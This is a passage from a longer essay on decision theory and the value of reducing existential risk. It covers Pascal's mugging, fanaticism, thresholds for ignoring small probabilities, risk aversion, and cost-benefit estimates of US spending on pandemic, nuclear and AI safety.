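It is easy to overstate how much uncertainty about the risk strengthens the case for reducing it. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a world where the risk is 20% per century forever and one where it is 0.01%. Under the Simple Model, a programme that cuts this century's risk by a relative 10% is worth 0.1v in either world, so its expected value is 0.1v. Applying the 10% cut to the average risk this century (about 10%) and multiplying by the average value of the future (about 5,000v) would give about 50v, which is 500 times too high. That calculation ignores that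 the future is worth far less in the world where the programme reduces risk most.

A commenter on the forum version noticed this problem. Only scenarios that are dangerous now and safe later add much to the value of a relative reduction. The problem also affects another popular reply, that survival is evidence of safety. If humanity survives 79 centuries, the risk was probably lower than we feared, so our estimate for the 80th century should be lower too. This is correct and makes the expected future longer, but if the risk in each possible world is constant, a relative reduction this century is still worth only fv.

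Thorstad accepts that even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the time of perils can, on many assumptions, make prevention enormously valuable. One of his replies is that a weaker version might be true, in which the risk falls for a while but rises again whenever someone invents a new weapon. Occasional bad centuries would be enough to shorten the future drastically. He also argues that uncertainty about the risk is only one of many reasons to lower the estimated value of prevention. If work on the far future seems 10^15 times as good as the alternatives, a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting safety reduces the advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory and about whether the future will be good may reduce it further.

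Thorstad also thinks the hypothesis deserves very little credence without a positive argument for it, perhaps less than one in a billion. It requires the risk to have been moderate for a long time, to have risen recently, and to soon fall almost to nothing and stay there forever, and few quantities in nature behave like this.

That seems much too low. The long record of human survival implies that the risk was low for most of our history. Anyone who thinks it is high now already accepts one large change, and a return to the earlier level isn't obviously stranger than a high risk that lasts for thousands of years. One commenter made this argument and faced a good objection. If large changes are rare, the present danger may well persist, and if the risk goes up and down, periods of high risk will keep returning. He conceded that such considerations might justify being 90% to 99.9% confident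 that the time of perils hypothesis is false, but no more.

Even 99.9% confidence that risk will stay constant leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting safety. With the figures used above, that chance would add 0.2v to the value of a 10% reduction in risk, twice what a constant risk contributes. But the total would be only 0.3v, which is not astronomical. For such a small chance to produce a very large value, the safe future must be much longer than a million years or much richer than the present. The case for prevention then rests on a small chance of an enormous benefit.

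## Whether very small chances should guide decisions

If 10^24 people could live after us, a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving them is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. Critics of the stakes argument think this reasoning lets far-fetched possibilities override everything else we care about. The argument may rely on a tiny chance that one person averts a catastrophe, a tiny chance that humanity fills the galaxy if it survives, or both.

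### Pascal's mugging

In the best-known example, *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The number 3^^3 is 3^27, about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

The threat is absurd, but Yudkowsky's difficulty is that its probability doesn't fall as fast as the number of victims grows. One precise version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so adding an arrow barely lowers the probability of the threat while enormously increasing the number of victims. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution.

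One of his readers suggested that the possibilities cancel out, because paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. Another answered that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. With so many lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance is enough to determine whether to pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with the philosopher Blaise Pascal, using much smaller numbers:

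1. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, he will get back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses.
2. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that he finds the larger promise much less believable, since he doubts the man has 20,000 livres.
3. The mugger now claims magic powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he has these powers and will use them as promised.
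4. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which gives an expected gain of 100 days for the price of one.

Pascal values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

His best defence was to lower the probability as the promise grew, as he did in the second step. To be safe from every such offer, he would have to give a promise of N days a probability below 1 in N, however large N became. That rule is reasonable when the mugger has to find the money, but it is hard to see what evidence could justify it for every possible claim.

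Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. In a pub, a stranger tries to get a pint from one of Pascal's descendants by appealing to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. Everyday actions could conceivably affect whether humanity survives, and nobody can show that the chance of this is zero.

Supporters of the stakes argument need to explain why it doesn't commit them to buying the pint. Their best answer is that refusing to buy it seems just as likely to save the world as buying it, whereas we have some reason to think that a vaccine stockpile makes extinction less likely. But this only shows that the stranger's case is poor. If he found weak evidence that the pint would help, expected value would again favour buying it.

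### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

Fanaticism is the willingness to give up a certain good for a chance of a greater one, however small the chance, provided the greater good is large enough. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the principle for losses: however bad an outcome is, a tiny risk of some far greater disaster would be worse. Anyone who accepts the total view and ranks options by expected value has to be a fanatic, because the total view sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

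Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives an extreme example of letting very small chances guide decisions. A donor can spend $2,000 on preventing one death from malaria with certainty, or on speculative research into running happy minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. Expected value would favour the research even if it had only a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he thinks rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences.

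Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the problem with a story. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the probability of getting it. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

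Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risk must do one of three things:

- accept the whole series of trades, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism
- refuse a trade at some point, however large the extra prize and however small the extra risk, which they call timidity
- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C

Timidity requires rejecting some clear improvements, even though it looks like common sense. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A new version wins in the same cases, but saves 10,000 people with a probability of 9.9% and 999 with a probability of 0.1%. This is clearly better. Each later version multiplies the large number by ten and takes one person off the small number. After 1,000 changes in total, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves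 nobody. Someone who is timid about this case must say that the final ticket is no better than the original. They must therefore reject at least one of the changes, although each saves at most one fewer person, and only with a probability of 0.1%.

The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra lives matter less and less as the total approaches it. The value of rescuing someone today then depends on how much good the universe already contains. Wilkinson points out that, on this view, we might need to study ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help, even though nothing we do can affect the ancient Egyptians. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of very poor people could become trivial because life went well in distant galaxies long ago.

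Recklessness also causes serious problems. A reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, so the possibility of an infinite heaven could determine all their decisions. They can also value a gamble more than any of its possible prizes. The simplest example is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Every prize is finite, so whatever such a person won, they would want to exchange it for another turn.

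### Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton suggest the more direct solution of ignoring outcomes whose probability is low enough. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. It solves the problem of Bostrom's mugger, since Pascal can treat a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance as zero.

Smith argues from the limits of human thought. Everyone ignores outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, but nobody can calculate every probability with unlimited precision, so a practical rule must allow a margin of error. An outcome whose probability falls within that margin may also count as zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below a threshold, we may also ignore anything below twice the threshold, then three times, until we may ignore everything. (Smith himself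 prefers a threshold that varies from one choice to another, which needn't exclude fanaticism.)

Monton argues that very small chances should not guide our decisions, because we only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but no one lives long enough to expect a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance to happen. Wilkinson finds this more persuasive for choices about one's own life than for moral choices, since how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people.

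Beckstead and Thomas identify two flaws in the proposal. First, the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of 50%, but it covers countless slightly different lives, each with a probability below any threshold. They fix this by ignoring the extreme ends of the range of results instead of individual outcomes. The second flaw remains even after this change. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differed by only a few trillionths of a percent.

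Defenders of a threshold can answer that any threshold looks arbitrary up close, and that an arbitrary one is better than obeying Pascal's muggers. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled reason to ignore some probabilities and concedes that some arbitrariness remains. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, is less troubled and regards decision theory as a tool that we can set aside when it gives bad results, as people did for most of history.

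Wilkinson answers the appeal to common sense with evidence that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that 1 in a million "is basically zero", but it is weaker evidence that we should fund positronium research.

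Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy all the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up very plausible principles, such as the principle that any outcome could be better or worse. But the argument for being a fanatic relies on more contentious premises. He therefore suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked, so that they have neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences.

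The stakes argument doesn't require full fanaticism. A person who ignored every probability below 1 in 10^30 would not be a fanatic, but could still devote their life to a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. Whether they should depends on how small the probabilities are in the choices people actually face.

### Why society's chance is larger than one person's

People who work on existential risk often answer that the risk isn't tiny. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that "Pascal's mugging" has become a name for any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes. A 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe this century, or even a 1 in 100 chance, would be higher than the chance of some events that governments routinely prepare for.

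This is a good answer for society as a whole, provided society can reduce the danger. If it could cut the risk from 10% to 5%, doing so would have a 1 in 20 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and no sensible rule ignores chances of that size. Schmidt and Barrett think longtermism about institutions can often avoid fanaticism because institutions usually have a much better chance of making a difference than individuals do.

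A single donor has only a very small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing one. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a $4,000 gift has a 1 in 25 billion chance. With 10^14 future people, that gift is worth 4,000 lives in expectation, compared with about one life saved if the money is spent on bednets. But the gift to AI safety will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe.

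Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours compares work to reduce existential risk with voting. Hardly anyone decides an election, but few people think voting is fanatical. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. The vote is then worth $30,000 to the public in expectation, which is a good return on an hour's effort.

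Schmidt and Barrett describe a similar argument about buying chicken. One customer's decision to stop usually has no effect, but occasionally it causes the shop to order less. If a shop cut its order by 1,000 chickens for every 1,000 customers who gave up meat, each customer would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sparing 1,000 birds.

These examples show that a very small chance of making a difference can be a good reason to act. The table compares the voter with three people who work on or pay for existential risk reduction. Each programme is hypothetical and employs 100,000 people.

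| Person | Chance that this person makes the difference | Chance that the whole group does |
|---|---|---|
| Voter on the winning side | 1 in 10 million | Nearly certain |
| Worker in a programme that cuts the risk by 5 points | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 |
| Worker in a programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 points | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Donor of $4,000 to a $1 billion AI safety fund | 1 in 25 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

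The comparison with voting works well for the first programme, whose workers are more likely than the voter to change the outcome. It works badly for the donor, because the donor's chance is 2,500 times smaller than the voter's and the donor's whole group will almost certainly achieve nothing. The voter also knows that the votes together settle the result, while the donor has to trust an estimate that no one can check.

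Voting also takes much less time than a career, an hour compared with about 80,000. For each hour of work, even someone in the first programme has only a 1 in 160 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Wiblin's comparison therefore supports acting on small chances, but it doesn't show that any particular small chance is worth a career.

### One act or a whole policy

If people may ignore small probabilities, they must decide whether to ignore them for each act separately or only when the combined probability across many acts is small. Ignoring them for each act can lead to disaster. Suppose a million laboratories each run an experiment with an independent 1 in a million chance of releasing a deadly virus. Each could dismiss its own risk as negligible, but a regulator has to consider the total risk, because the chance of at least one release is 63%.

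The same reasoning seems to favour the donor. Their $4,000 is part of a $1 billion fund, the fund is part of everything humanity does to protect itself, and a larger group of efforts has a larger chance of success. But the donor decides only where their own $4,000 goes. There is also no obvious place to stop widening the group, so if we ignored chances below 1 in a million, we would approve or reject the same gift depending on how we described it.

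Expected value has the advantage of avoiding this problem, because the donors' shares add up to the value of the fund. But Wilkinson's argument that maximising expected value is a good policy for everyone relies on the law of large numbers, which requires many separate gambles. If 1,000 projects each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. If the chance were 1 in 25 billion, humanity would need about 17 billion independent attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

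Efforts to prevent extinction aren't independent of each other. If the main approach to AI safety rests on a mistake, everyone who funds it fails together, and humanity can't average the result over many attempts. A policy of backing long shots is therefore much easier to defend for medical research, where thousands of projects succeed or fail separately, than for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

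### How our influence fades over time

So far the small probability has been the chance of averting a catastrophe. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020) examines whether the later effects of our actions become so unpredictable that near-term benefits outweigh them, however important the far future is.

Tarsney compares spending money on humanity's long-term survival with spending it on people in the near future. He assumes that each later year brings some chance of an event that cancels the effect of what we did. For example, humanity might survive this century thanks to us and then die out for another reason. Or, if we failed, another intelligent species might eventually evolve and build a civilisation.

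He considers one future in which civilisation stays the same size and another in which it spreads through space at a steady speed, so that its value eventually grows with the cube of time. In a simplified calculation, if the yearly chance of an event that cancels our influence is r, that influence lasts 1/r years on average. The total benefit is then proportional to 1/r if value is constant, and to 6/r^4 if value grows with the cube of time from the start.

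| Yearly chance of cancellation | Average duration of our influence | Benefit with constant value | Benefit with cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 6 × 10^12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 100,000 | 6 × 10^20 |

Making the chance of cancellation 100 times smaller makes the benefit 100 times larger if value is constant, but 100 million times larger if it grows with the cube of time. Now suppose someone is 99% confident in the higher rate and 1% confident in the lower one. With cubic growth, the unlikely case contributes about a million times as much to the expected benefit as the likely one. (These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't Tarsney's own estimates.)

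Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds up well if we maximise expected value, even though our influence fades over time. But on some widely held views about the future, that result depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Anyone unwilling to rely on such small probabilities needs another reason to think that humanity's prospects are both stable and vast.

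Institutions face this problem too. A government may have a substantial chance of averting a catastrophe, such as 1 in 20, but still rely on a remote possibility of space settlement when it calculates the value of doing so. Assuming 10^14 future people instead of 10^24 reduces this problem but also weakens the case for prevention.

### What risk aversion changes

Risk-averse people prefer saving 10 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 9 or 11. Whether this attitude favors bednets over existential risk reduction depends on which risk they want to avoid.

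The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which cautious people give extra weight to bad results. With two possible results, an option is worth

value = worse result + r(p) × (better result − worse result)

where p is the probability of the better result. For a cautious person r(p) is smaller than p, and a simple choice is r(p) = p^2.

If donors apply this caution to the difference their own gift makes, long shots look much worse. The value of a 1 in 25 billion chance of saving 10^14 lives falls from 4,000 lives in expectation to less than a millionth of a life. But the same chance of saving 10^24 lives is still worth 1,600 lives. Beckstead and Thomas explain that this kind of caution can't rule out fanaticism unless value has a limit, because however much it shrinks a small probability, a large enough payoff makes up for it.

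Donors who apply the theory to the fate of humanity get the opposite result. If extinction has a value of 0 and survival a value of 1, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.1% raises the value of humanity's prospects from 0.64 to about 0.6416. That gain is 1.6 times as large as it would be without risk aversion. Preventing extinction works like insurance because it makes the bad outcome less likely.

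Mogensen points out that survival is a gamble, because a larger civilisation could produce far more suffering. Suppose survival has an 80% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 20% chance of a terrible one worth −200. Its expected value is 40. But for a cautious person who weights probabilities by r(p) = p^2, the 80% chance counts as 0.64, so survival is worth −200 + 0.64 × 300 = −8. They would prefer extinction, which has a value of 0.

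Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion from a principle of Buchak's. She argues that when we take risks for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. We can't know future people's attitudes, so we should be very cautious with their lives. Pettigrew infers that people who care only about how good outcomes are should prefer extinction.

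Mogensen doubts that Buchak's principle applies in this way. He describes a lottery in which two cautious people both prefer one option, although the other is certain to give them more well-being in total. Respecting their attitudes means choosing the option they prefer. We should therefore apply the caution to each person's own prospects, not to humanity's total well-being. This argument is hard to extend to extinction, though, because choices about extinction risk also determine who will exist.

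### When only present people count

The theoretical problem also arises for a person who counts only people now alive. Bostrom's mugger initially promises Pascal extra days of his own life, without mentioning future generations. Wilkinson notes that some person-affecting views also lead to fanatical conclusions when combined with expected value, because they set no limit on how good an outcome can be.

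In practice, counting only present lives limits the stakes. The table shows what chance of preventing extinction an action needs to be worth as much as saving one life for certain.

| Lives that extinction would cost | Chance needed to match one life saved |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone now alive) | 1 in 8 billion |
| 10^14 | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 10^24 | 1 in 10^24 |

If the number of lives at stake is limited to 8 billion, the donor of $4,000 no longer faces a hard philosophical choice. A 1 in 25 billion chance of saving them all is worth at most a third of a life, so bednets are better even by expected value. The pint in Balfour's pub isn't worth buying either, unless the chance that it saves the world is far higher than anyone believes. The limit would rise if survival allowed people now alive to live for thousands of years, as some enthusiasts for advanced AI hope.

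Even if we leave out future generations, it is still unclear whether someone should choose a career with a very small chance of preventing extinction. A 1 in 2 million chance is worth up to 4,000 present lives, far more than most people could save by giving to charity. But the worker has a 99.99995% chance of making no difference, and if the probability is weighted by r(p) = p^2, the same career is worth only 0.002 lives.

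## Government spending judged by benefits to people alive today

A national government can pay for a reduction in risk that no donor or worker could achieve alone, and it can spread the cost over millions of taxpayers who all benefit. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide whether to adopt a safety rule. An agency estimates how much money the benefits are worth to citizens and compares the total with the cost.

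### The $400 billion programme

The proposed ten-year programme covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI. To guard against pandemics, the government would develop protective equipment and prototype vaccines, and make laboratories safer. It would also build a Nucleic Acid Observatory to monitor waterways and wastewater for biological agents that are becoming more common, so that officials could notice a new disease without knowing in advance what to look for. To reduce the risk of nuclear war, it would take land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert and keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. It would also fund research on AI safety and governance.

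| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in President Biden's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear measures | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. About 94% of the itemised money goes to preventing pandemics.

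### What the programme is worth

Economists estimate how much people value safety by asking what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or by observing how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of that range.

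Their calculation has six steps:

1. Ord's estimates imply a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. The programme cuts this decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.
3. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so an American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
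4. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
5. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. Agencies discount benefits that arrive later. At 7% a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion shrinks to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by $246 billion, even assuming that the government pays everything at the start and gets nothing back until the decade ends. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if we ignore everyone born later.

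As in the earlier examples, the starting risk never enters the multiplication, but it affects whether a cut of 0.1 points is believable.

### How large the effect has to be

At a cost of $400 billion, the programme breaks even if it cuts the decade's risk by about 0.062 points. That is about 3% of the risk if the risk is 1.85%, but about 31% of it if the risk is only 0.2%. The table repeats the test with other values that Shulman and Thornley discuss. (They don't give break-even figures. These are new calculations from their numbers.)

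| How the government values the benefit | Cut needed to break even | As a share of a 1.85% risk | As a share of a 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | 0.062 points | 3% | 31% |
| Same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | 0.077 points | 4% | 39% |
| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | 0.025 points | 1% | 12% |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% | 0.097 points | 5% | 49% |
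| $50,000 per year of healthy life, 7% | 0.19 points | 10% | 97% |

The last two rows use a measure common in medicine. American analysts often cite $50,000 as the most a treatment should cost per year of healthy life it adds. Shulman and Thornley say that this figure dates from the mid-1990s, and that inflation and economic growth since then would bring it above $100,000.

A decade risk of 0.2% is low but not absurd. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and about a 9% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. A disaster that kills 5 billion people is between these two in severity, so their forecasts imply a risk of between 0.13% and 1.2% per decade if it stays constant. To pay for itself, the programme would have to remove almost half the risk near the bottom of that range, but only about a twentieth near the top.

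### What supports the assumed effect

Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours but differ in the details we are unsure of, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence suggests it is likely. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this "a low bar".

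The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture, but it adds no evidence. If the risk is 1.85%, between 18 and 19 worlds in every 1,000 suffer a catastrophe, and the programme has to save one of them. That seems a more modest demand than saving one of only two, as the programme would have to do if the risk were 0.2%. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which would prevent more than a quarter of the catastrophes that Ord's figures imply. With that cut, each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

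Toby Ord, who read a draft, doubted that the calculation was strong enough to persuade a government. He argued that analysts distrust large spending decisions that depend on guesswork, and that officials can fund the parts of a programme separately. If the whole package only just passes a cost-benefit test, some of its parts probably fail. Thornley replied that he and Shulman had chosen cautious figures at every step, so each part might well pass with more reasonable ones.

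Splitting the programme by danger shows that its parts face very different tests. The next table uses the cautious $7 million per life and 7% discount rate, and converts Ord's estimates for the century into constant rates per decade. (These are also new calculations.)

| Part | Cost | Risk per decade | Cut needed to break even | Share of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $300 billion | 0.30% | 0.046 points | 15% |
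| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.0015 points | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.0015 points | 0.15% |

The AI and nuclear measures are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if they achieve very little. Even if Ord had overestimated the risk from AI by a factor of 20, the AI measures would need to remove only about 3% of it. The pandemic measures have to achieve far more to be worthwhile. However, Ord's pandemic figure leaves out disasters from which humanity would eventually recover, and including those would reduce how much the measures need to achieve.

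Better evidence for the pandemic measures comes from pandemics that don't end civilisation. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Cutting the annual chance by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think such a cut is easy to achieve. It would mean preventing one such pandemic in five. Someone still has to show that the programme could do this, but the estimates of how often such pandemics occur and how much damage they do are based on experience.

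Smaller countries have a weaker case for acting alone. Ord points out that the United Kingdom has about a fifth of the American population and uses a value of a statistical life about a fifth as high as the one in the chapter. The same reduction in risk would therefore be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to its government, or around $26 billion. Shulman and Thornley recommend sharing the cost. By their cautious estimate, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could still be worthwhile for a group of countries. Ord replies that countries often fail to reach such agreements even when all would gain, and that relying on treaties weakens the case.

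### Posner and Jones

The American judge Richard Posner applied this method to the end of the world before Shulman and Thornley did. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such disasters. He also noted that counting future generations could justify extremely costly measures.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) models the risk from AI alone. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the average American produces in a year.

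In the model, society divides its income between consumption and safety, and a single danger of extinction arrives at the end of a period, usually ten years. The best division satisfies

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of an average American's consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

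For more precise answers, Jones assumes that risk responds to spending as follows:

risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−αx)

where δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction that money can remove, x is the amount spent and α measures how well it works. In his main case δ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. He changes one assumption at a time:

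| Case | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some concern for future people | 29.5% |

Only the last row includes future generations. It counts as many future people as there are people today, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of an average American. Giving future generations even this little weight nearly doubles the recommended spending.

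Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was too low or spending reduced it too little. In the main case, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% would make zero the best amount. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade, so the best amount in this model would probably be zero under their estimate.

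The larger recommendations are also doubtful for a reason that has nothing to do with forecasts. In the main case, spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of income. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since a life is worth 180 years of consumption, and the model treats income and consumption as the same, a reduction of 0.33 points is worth about 0.6 years. People would therefore pay more than twice what they get. The discrepancy appears to come from how the March 2025 version of the paper handles time, because the spending lasts ten years but the equation charges people for only one year of lost consumption. (This check is a new calculation from the paper's own numbers.)

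Spreading the cost properly would reduce the rough answer from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year. That is still more than 500 times what the world spends on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, which Shulman and Thornley put at less than $100 million a year. So the model can still support much more spending than today, but only if safety work is as effective as the rough calculation assumes.

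The two papers make very different assumptions about how much risk the money would remove. In the Jones model's main case, the first $400 billion would remove about 0.45% of the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum would remove about 5% of the combined risk from their three dangers, roughly twelve times as large a fraction. Early spending may well be unusually productive because so few people work on these problems, but neither paper measures how productive it would be.

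Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still recommends spending at least 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year. He has suggested paying for safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI.

### The charge that the stakes argument overshoots

If preventing 181,500 expected deaths justifies spending $400 billion, counting future generations ought to justify spending far more. Shulman and Thornley see this as a defect because they think a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to impose extreme burdens on people alive today for minute reductions in risk.

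Suppose the government valued 10^14 future lives at $7 million each and didn't discount them. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion would save 100,000 of those lives in expectation, worth $700 billion. That is more than the value of the whole programme, which cuts the risk of catastrophe by a million times as much.

Shulman and Thornley write that such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on any technology that carried even a slight risk. It might also build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else, trained to rebuild civilisation. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place, because most citizens would withdraw their support. They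 also warn against mixing the two methods, which they say a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny does. The paper counts future lives when calculating the cost of saving a life, then compares the result with the limits that governments use for saving present lives.

Ord replied that believing people matter equally whenever they live doesn't commit anyone to demanding vast sacrifices, just as believing they matter equally wherever they are born doesn't. A moral theory can limit what a government may force some people to give up for others. Other reasons to prevent extinction, such as our debt to earlier generations, don't grow with the number of future people, so they needn't imply excessive sacrifices. Ord's own proposals were modest. The world was spending less than a thousandth of 1% of its income on existential risk, and he suggested raising that a hundredfold at first, with 1% as a possible later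 target.

He also disliked the word "unacceptable". Voters elect leaders partly to exercise moral judgement, and we admire some leaders, including those who helped end slavery, for moving ahead of public opinion. If the objection is only that voters would refuse to pay, "infeasible" would be a better word. Shulman and Thornley answered that there would also be something wrong with imposing a policy that cost people far more than they were willing to give, though they didn't mean small inefficiencies, such as spending $10 million to save a tenth of a life.

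They conceded that some arguments for protecting the future don't lead to excessive spending. But an official can't use those arguments to work out how much a project has to reduce the risk per $1 billion to be worth funding.

This answer is right about Ord's moral reasons but unfair about his budget. A government can spend a fixed share of its income on prevention, funding the most effective projects first and stopping when the money runs out. Legislatures set many budgets this way. The method gives officials a stopping point, but someone still has to choose the share, and neither Ord's principles nor anyone else's determine whether it should be 0.1% or 1%. Cost-benefit analysis also takes one of its main inputs from outside moral theory, since the value of a statistical life depends on what people happen to be willing to pay.

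### How much a longtermist government would add

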